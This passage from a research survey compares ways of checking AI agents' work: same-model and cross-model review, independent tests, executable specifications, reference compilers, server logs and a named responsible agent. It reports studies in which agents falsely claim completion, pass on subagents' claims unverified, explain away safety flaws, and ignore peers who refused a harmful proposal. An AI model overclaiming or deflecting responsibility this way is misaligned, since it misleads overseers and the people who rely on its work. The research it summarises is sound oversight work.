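inertia: |m(t + 2) − m(t + 1)| < |m(t + 1) − m(t)|

Suppose four reviewers give scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4 in the first round, 3, 4, 4 and 4 in the second, and all give 4 in the third. The variance falls from 0.5 to about 0.19 and then to 0, which is conformity. The average rises from 3 to 3.75 and then to 4, closer to the top of the scale, which is polarisation. The average rises by 0.75 after the first round but by only 0.25 after the second, which is inertia.

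Ganesh and colleagues found all three tendencies in their panels. The variance usually fell by at least half, and the last change in the average was at most about a fifth of the first. These trends are not faults in themselves, because honest reviewers would produce exactly the scores in the example if the programmer had fixed every problem by the third round. Somebody has to examine the code to find out whether the reviewers' confidence is justified.

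The researchers did this with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known types of vulnerability. They used 280 unfinished programs designed to tempt a model into writing insecure code. Review cut the overall rate of vulnerabilities by up to half. But in the code that the panel rated 3 or higher, certain vulnerabilities became more common from round to round, such as forwarding users to any web address an attacker supplies or letting an attacker write false entries into the program's log. Several of the same vulnerabilities also became more common with different models.

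Ganesh and colleagues give two causes. The programmer kept introducing these flaws, and the reviewers scored more leniently over time, so that once they had judged the code ready, they missed flaws that came back. More lenient scoring can raise the count even if the code gets no worse, because more code passes the threshold of 3. The higher count still matters to users, because they would be running the approved code.

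Neither repeating the experiment ten times with different random draws nor combining models from different developers noticeably reduced the problem. The repeats changed the details of the code and the scores, but the trends remained under both approaches.

This second result is limited because the four reviewers in the programming experiment all ran the same model, although it differed from the author's. Each panel member ran a different model only in a separate experiment on job applications. There, the researchers gave one member biased instructions for two rounds, and the others adopted its bias and kept it after the researchers removed the instructions. A mixed panel therefore does not protect against errors that one member passes to the others, which fits with the Village, where false claims spread between models from rival developers. Whether a panel of four different models would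 have caught more of the recurring vulnerabilities remains untested.

An easy precaution is to collect every reviewer's findings before any reviewer reads another's. Ganesh and colleagues did not test this, but the resolver and the challenger in *VeriHarness* work this way.

Errors can coincide even among different models that never communicate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when less than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that neither model family, prompt style nor the random seed used in training explained the errors its judges shared. Still, a different model is likely to share fewer errors with the original than another copy would.

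### One review from another model

Song compared the two options directly, with the same number of reviews for each. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 pieces of work and also reviewed them, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two older Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the main comparison, Claude and GPT-5.4 each received only the work, in a fresh session.

Two reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The difference is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22 percentage points. Claude and GPT-5.4 both found 35 of the 85 errors (41%), and each found some that the other missed. Adding a third review, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total only to 58%.

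Most of the advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from using a different model. On its own it found 64 errors, as many as two reviews by Claude. In the 29 pieces of work for which Song had complete records, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest model, also came from another developer but scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

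Which model did better also depended on the type of work. Claude's F1 was slightly higher than GPT-5.4's on programs (40.7% against 37.2%) but much lower on tutorials (24.5% against 42.1%). Another model also has its own knowledge gaps. Of the 1,995 false alarms raised by GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models, 136 came from treating real features or tools as nonexistent.

Song is the study's only author, and the data behind its main result have several weaknesses. An audit found that in one set of reviews in the original session, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song excluded that set, along with 14 failed sessions. The remaining Claude reviews have no raw output to check them against. The figures of 42.7% and 56.7% come from the best run. Across all runs, pairs of Claude reviews found between 30% and 42.7%, and mixed pairs found between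 44.7% and 56.7%, so mixed pairs kept their advantage.

Other weaknesses could bias the comparison in either direction. Software judged whether a review had found an error, partly by matching Korean keywords. Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English in the first run, so the software may have undercounted the errors Claude found. But Claude had also planted the errors deliberately, and a copy of Claude would probably recognise those more easily than the unintended mistakes Claude makes in ordinary work. The experiment may therefore understate how much another model helps against common-cause errors.

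Song also repeated the comparison on ReaLMistake, a public collection of real errors made by older models. Two reviews by different models found 0.5 percentage points more of these errors than two reviews by the same model, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

### When the second model is the weaker one

Swapping the roles of two models shows how much the result depends on the reviewer's ability. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as author and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft program but could not run it, then submitted either the same program or a corrected one. The table shows how many of the final programs passed all the tests.

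| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude was the better reviewer of GPT-5.5's drafts, but a copy of GPT-5.5 also helped a good deal, repairing 21 programs and breaking 6. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired 3 programs and broke 13, while a copy of Claude repaired 3 and broke 3. Always using a different model as the reviewer would therefore have made Claude's work worse.

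The large gain from Claude's reviews also reflects more than checking. The reviewer hands in a complete program, so a strong reviewer can solve the problem again from scratch. Claude did slightly better writing alone than correcting GPT-5.5's drafts, at about half the cost. On these problems, anyone with access to both models would have done best to let Claude write the program and skip the review.

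*When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* reports a similar reversal. An extra answer from the same model changed nothing, but a verdict from a different model raised accuracy on the close votes by 24.2 percentage points. With the two models' roles exchanged, the different model's verdict lowered accuracy by 11.2 points.

A second model can make close votes worse even when it is about as accurate overall as the first. In a small programming test, the two models had almost the same overall accuracy, but adding the second made the close votes 24.5 points worse. There were only 14 close votes, so the size of the loss is very uncertain. The likely reason for the loss is that close votes occur on questions that divide the first model's copies, and a second model with the same average accuracy may be unusually weak on those questions.

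### Ten reviewers of finished code

The least encouraging evidence comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), in which fresh contexts did not lead unsupervised programming agents to find the mistakes of earlier sessions. The agents received 20 successive requests for the same program, and each request began in a fresh context with the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agents never saw the results. On average, the ten models ended with a fully working program in 51% of attempts. Requests that started from code with an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code. Depending on the model, the agents eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of the test failures.

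Cuadron and Gupta then tested whether the same models could catch these mistakes as reviewers. They took 109 wrong implementations from each model and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models reviewed all 1,090 pairs, one implementation at a time, without knowing which model had written it. The reviewers could explore the program and run their own tests. The last column below is the percentage of correct implementations the reviewer accepted minus the percentage of wrong ones it accepted. A reviewer that guessed would score 0, and a perfect one would score 100.

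| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Difference in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 15 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 8 points |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 4 points |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 4 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 1 point |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −2 points |

Overall, the ten reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted nearly everything. The three GPT models were much stricter, but they rejected correct code about as often as wrong code. Half of the submissions were wrong, and only 54% of the code that Opus 5.5 accepted was correct, so its verifier gain was about four points. GPT-5's gain was 28 points when it marked steps in olympiad proofs.

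The GPT reviewers were about 30 percentage points more likely to reject another model's code than their own, whether the code was right or wrong. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong implementations. They also rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct code, compared with 45% to 61% of other models' correct code. They were therefore hardly any better at telling right code from wrong when reviewing another model's work than when reviewing their own. This makes their stricter treatment of other models' wrong code weaker evidence for using a reviewer from another developer than it would be alone.

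One possible explanation is that a model settles on its own reading of a request and then rejects code that follows another reading, even a correct one. Claude Opus 5.5 also accepted 91% of its own wrong code, compared with 75% of other models' wrong code. For four of the ten reviewers, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

A strict reviewer can still be useful where a missed error does far more harm than a needless revision. But GPT-6 Astra would send back more than half of correct work, by Cuadron and Gupta's figures. An agent that revises correct code may break it, as GPT-5.5 did with Claude's programs.

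### Why other models did better on puzzles and mathematics

These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, who found that models gained most from checking answers from another model family, but the studies set very different tasks. Lu and colleagues saw the largest gains on Sudoku and mathematics, where an answer is definitely right or wrong and can be checked from the problem alone. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, a reviewer had to work out what a written request implied for an existing program. For nearly every model, the most common fault was that new code broke something the request had not mentioned, which a reviewer can easily miss if it compares the code only with the request.

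The errors had also been checked to different degrees. Lu and colleagues took wrong answers straight from the model that produced them, whereas the programming agents had written and run tests and submitted their work only when they believed it was finished. This had probably removed most errors that a model could easily notice, as happens when strong reasoning models check their work while solving a problem. The same checking seems to limit how much other models can add as reviewers, because many of the mistakes that survive testing are hard for all of them to catch.

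The reviewers also had different information. In *VeriHarness* they could compare ten attempts and search the source files, while in Song's main comparison they saw only one piece of work. Giving GPT-5.4 the original request barely changed its score, so a longer prompt is not necessarily more informative. The biggest help to Opus 4.8 was having another answer to compare, which its own copies provided.

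The studies also count success differently. Song counts every error that at least one review found, so a second review can't lower the total, however many false alarms it raises. In the reviews by GPT-5.4, more than 70% of the reported problems were not planted errors, although some may have been real faults. Cuadron and Gupta require a single verdict and penalise both passing bad work and failing good work. A different model can therefore point out more possible errors worth checking and still be a poor judge of whether the work should pass.

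Averages over many pairs don't show the differences in ability that decided the outcome for Claude and GPT-5.5. A strong model has plenty to correct when it checks a weaker one, but the best author on a project can be checked only by weaker models or by a copy of itself. A copy with a fresh context and a narrow question may be the better reviewer, at least until someone has measured how often the other models accept wrong work and reject correct work of the same kind. Skill at the task doesn't reliably predict those error rates. GPT-6 Astra finished third of ten at writing the programs, but its verdicts on them were barely better than chance.

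## Checks that rest on outside evidence and assigned responsibility

A reviewer that only reads a piece of work has to judge it by its model's existing knowledge, which is the same as the author's if they share a model. Outside evidence is information that none of the copies produced, such as a client's specification, the output of a trusted program, a delivery receipt or an automatic log of an agent's actions. If all the agents building the theatre's website believe that its prices are in pence, a bank statement showing what one customer paid would show whether they are right.

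If copies of a model would all make the same mistake about a claim, their agreement barely changes the odds that the claim is true. A mail server's log can change the odds much more. If the log lists 99% of the messages the server accepted and, through some fault, 1% of those it did not, then finding a message in the log multiplies the odds that the server accepted it by 99.

Outside evidence can also be wrong, as the theatre's old seating plan was. Many projects have no ready reference like the one the software in *From Spark to Fire* relies on.

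### Tests that repeat the builder's mistake

A test of a program consists of an input and an expected result. When the agent that wrote the program also writes the test, the program and the expected result usually come from the same reading of the request. For example, an agent writing a membership program for a theatre might take "one month later" to mean 30 days. Its program will then turn 31 January into 2 March, and its test will pass because it also expects 2 March. If the theatre's terms say that a one-month membership bought on 31 January ends on 28 February, a test based on that example will fail.

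Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much worse a model's tests are when they are written after faulty code. They had five models attempt programming exercises ten times each. From the programs that ran but gave some wrong results, they chose the one for each exercise whose fault was hardest to expose. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

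The drop from 25% to 14% suggests that a model bases some of its expected results on the code in its context. But even without the code, the models' tests missed three quarters of the faults. Some of these faults probably show up only with an unusual input, since the researchers had selected faults that few tests expose. In other cases the model may have misread the exercise the same way twice.

### Separate contexts or different models

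*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, October 2026) asks whether a checker needs only a separate context or also a different model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from written specifications, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans, and wrote its own tests for them. Other sessions of Sonnet 5.5, with fresh contexts, then wrote separate tests. Some saw only the specification, some also saw the program, and some wrote tests from the specification before they saw the program. GPT-5.5 also followed this last procedure.

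The researchers ran all the tests on 46 versions of the services, each with one small planted fault. The table gives the average share of faults caught over five runs.

| Author of the tests | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder, Sonnet 5.5 | 85.1% |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5, specification only | 90.6% |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5, specification and program together | 93.7% |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5, specification first, then program | 95.4% |
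| GPT-5.5, specification first, then program | 85.1% |

Sonnet's two-stage tests did better than the builder's on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34. They did better than GPT-5.5's on 13 faults and worse on none. Both results are statistically significant, so in this study a separate context helped, but using a different model gave no further benefit.

Neither comparison isolates a cause. The fresh sessions had testing as their only task and used many more tokens on it. Those that saw the program also received examples of small changes that their tests had missed. GPT-5.5 used about half as many tokens as Sonnet for the same procedure, and the study included only one model from each developer, so it can't separate a difference in training from a difference in ability or effort.

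The builder's programs passed every hidden test in all 15 runs. Sion and April warn that a program and its tests may share a misreading, but this never happened in their study, so the study can't show whether a copy of the same model would catch such an error. The builder's tests were just incomplete. For example, the payment service had to recognise a repeated payment even if the customer had logged out and in again. The builder programmed this correctly but never tested it, so a version that lost its record of the payment at logout still passed all the builder's tests.

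The fresh sessions that began with the specification also asked useful questions. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in one specification. Most of these sessions asked about at least one of two of the open points, one of which was whether an empty payment key is valid. The builder asked about neither. Such questions let a person decide before every copy adopts the same default.

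Independent tests can also be wrong. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the checkers' tests contradicted the correct program because the checker had misunderstood the specification or had settled a point the specification left open. A rule that blocked release after any failed test would have stopped a correct program in 8 of 15 runs with Sonnet's two-stage tests. The researchers originally counted 14 because their software ran some tests incorrectly. They discovered this when a builder rejected the supposed failures and explained what had gone wrong.

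### Specifications that software can run

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman argues that AI review is circular when there is no specification, because the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. A reviewer model from another developer may know more, but it has no statement of what the client wanted. Zietsman proposes an executable specification, a set of examples that each give a situation, an action and the required result. Software runs the examples, so the verdict doesn't depend on a model's judgment of what is plausible.

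Each of Zietsman's three experiments used five short programs with one bug planted in each. In the first, Claude found all five textbook bugs in every review without a specification. Circularity evidently does little harm when the reviewer already knows the rule. The second used rules from particular trades. One program calculated interest rates between two dates by the wrong market convention, and Claude declared it correct every time. The third was the four-reviewer test with the swapped fuel reserves. The executable specifications caught all 15 bugs across the three experiments.

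That perfect score is weak evidence about ordinary projects, because Zietsman wrote the examples to target the planted bugs. It shows that software can enforce a written rule, but not how many rules a real specification would leave out. If the specification is wrong, the software will approve a program that repeats the error. A specification is also not outside evidence if a copy of the model writes it from its own understanding of the task.

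Two accidents in the experiments suggest that a written rule can help even if software doesn't run it. When Zietsman first tried the second experiment, descriptions inside the programs stated the trade rules, and Claude compared the code with them. Zietsman had to remove the rules to test what Claude knew by itself. In the third experiment, Gemini opened the specification files before answering, so Zietsman had to repeat its reviews without giving it access to them.

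### Reviewers that seldom run the code

A correct description can also mislead a reviewer that treats it as proof of what the code does. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that people later found and fixed. The agents could run the code but did so in only 8% of their turns, while they spent 75% reading and searching.

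In a task from the browser-automation project Selenium, all the models endorsed a faulty condition, even though it contradicted the intended behaviour stated in both a code comment and the description of the change. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it. These two cases come from a close reading of 20 tasks, so they don't show how often this happens.

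The comment in the Selenium code was a kind of outside evidence because it correctly stated what the author wanted. In Zietsman's experiment, Claude found the bugs by comparing a similar statement with the code. The Selenium reviewers seem to have taken the comment as a description of what the code did. Running the condition on a suitable example would have shown that the code didn't match the comment.

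The six leading models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Running code sometimes helped with diagnosis. On a task from the video downloader yt-dlp, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the program and found that it worked on only two of the nine pages it tested. Yang and colleagues did not test whether making every agent run more code would raise the overall detection rate.

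Opus 5 did best, mentioning the known bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of tasks. The benchmark doesn't penalise false alarms, so this result is compatible with the poor verdicts that Cuadron and Gupta found when reviewers had to accept or reject whole programs. Adding reviewers brought modest gains. The table shows the share of known bugs that GPT-5.6 Sol found, split by whether people had caught the bug before or after adopting the change.

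| Method | Caught by people before | Caught by people after |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Three reviews by copies, combined | 68.0% | 53.6% |
| Three reviews by different models, combined | 66.8% | 52.8% |
| One review, with a request for more findings | 71.3% | 54.0% |

The last method cost slightly less than an ordinary review, while the combined reviews cost more than three times as much.

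### An existing compiler as a reference

A reference program can supply the correct result where nobody has written one down. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. At first, each agent could work on a different failure because there were hundreds of separate tests. The agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

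Carlini got the agents unstuck by using GCC, an established C compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. Halving the number of possible files each time would narrow 1,000 files to one in about ten rounds. The random selection also led agents to different faulty files, so they could again work on different bugs. Some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, and those needed a further search.

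The agents in this case were stuck because the kernel is one large task and they all hit the same next failure, not because they shared a false belief. The comparison would probably also work against a false belief, because a kernel with a badly compiled file can fail no matter how many agents think the file is correct.

The finished compiler cost just under $20,000, had about 100,000 lines and could build a working Linux kernel. Few projects start with a reference as good as GCC. Carlini warns that the tests have to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem.

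### What a log can establish

Many of an agent's claims about its own work, such as false claims of completion, are best checked against a record of what happened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the agent often already has this record, because the results of its tool calls are in its context. An agent that receives only another agent's report does not. The paper cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 sometimes passes on claims from the agents under it without verifying them.

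Claims of success need more checking than admissions of failure. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or only partial success. The paper also warns that a log entry marked "completed" doesn't prove that the intended result came about.

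*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) tested this difference in a service that stores files at several sites. Agents running seven different models had 30 seconds to copy a file to a particular site or delete it from every site. Some agents gave the site's ordinary name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the request but did not copy the file.

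Orzechowski and colleagues counted 21 false acceptances in 56 runs without an artificial fault when they relied on the agent's own report, and only one when they read the service's state once, at the time of the report. They identified false acceptances using separate software that checked for the required result every few seconds until the deadline and could return "not determined" if it had too little evidence. When this software decided which completions to accept, later observations contradicted none of those it accepted.

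### Making one agent responsible

A log helps only if someone reads it, and in a group each agent can assume that another already has. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams of copies chose less ethical options than a single agent running the same model. When some agents refused to help with a harmful business proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Simple forms of review did not remove the difference between teams and single agents.

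*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) investigated why, using five Claude models. Each software team had a project manager and eight programmers, all copies of one model. In one task, they built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient.

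No program could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget allowed the program to treat only 14 of the 100 test patients, but catching 95% of the 28 sepsis cases meant treating at least 27. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program treated. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's average safety score was 59 percentage points below a single agent's, whereas with Sonnet 4.6 the difference was about one point.

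Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to one another. Each programmer had one part to build, and the team was less likely than a single agent to test the whole program and notice that it missed sick patients. When an agent on the team did notice, it was less likely to try to fix the problem, and might leave it to someone else or explain it away. In the sepsis task, these behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the average gap. The researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them, so this figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

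The researchers tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The researchers also tried a safety lead, one programmer who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part of it, and a safety document, a specification that the manager wrote and shared before dividing the work. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, both for this task and for a second one, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation.

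| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |

Combining the document and the lead was the most reliable remedy. The lead alone worked well for sepsis but made no clear difference for news, where the group chat did slightly better. The chat's gain for sepsis was not statistically significant. The document did not make agents test the whole program more often, and the researchers infer it made them more cautious in their own parts.

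*Aligning AI Teams* measured safety, not factual error. A program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score in the sepsis task, although 72 of the 100 patients didn't have sepsis. The study also had no mixed teams, so it doesn't show that copies avoid responsibility more than different models would. It didn't test how agents handle false claims, but one inference from it is that an agent with a clear duty to check claims, and the power to correct them, may be less likely to leave the checking to others.

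### Checking that "the 300 emails were sent"

Suppose four copies are promoting the theatre's new season, and one writes in their shared notes that "the 300 emails were sent". A person first defines "sent" as accepted by the recipients' mail servers by Friday, because the agents might otherwise count every click on "Send". The check then has three steps.

1. Each agent privately answers how many emails went out and how it knows, before it sees the others' answers. All four answer 300, but three cite the shared note and only one remembers sending anything. The group therefore has at most one witness. This step is inferred, as none of the studies described here tested it on a claim of this kind. The closest evidence is that GPT-4o gave up fewer correct answers to its peers when it had instructions to settle on its own answer first.

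2. A script reads the mail server's record, which the agents can't edit. It finds 300 requests to 282 different addresses, since 18 were repeats. The recipients' servers returned 241 messages and accepted 41. The script checks again until Friday, because some messages may come back late, and reports "not determined" if the record is missing. Orzechowski and colleagues tested this kind of check on a file service. Its use for email is inferred.

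3. One named agent is answerable for the result and has permission to correct the notes, find better addresses and resend the messages. It replaces "300 sent" with "41 of 282 addresses accepted; 241 returned", adds a link to the record and lists the addresses still to find. It also tells the other agents which claim it has corrected. Srinivasan and colleagues tested a responsible agent on safety decisions, so its value for a factual claim is inferred. The advice to keep evidence with each result and list unfinished checks separately comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026).

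The responsible agent should take its figures from the script, because it runs on the same model as the others and may find "300 sent" as plausible as they did. Nobody has tested the three steps together.
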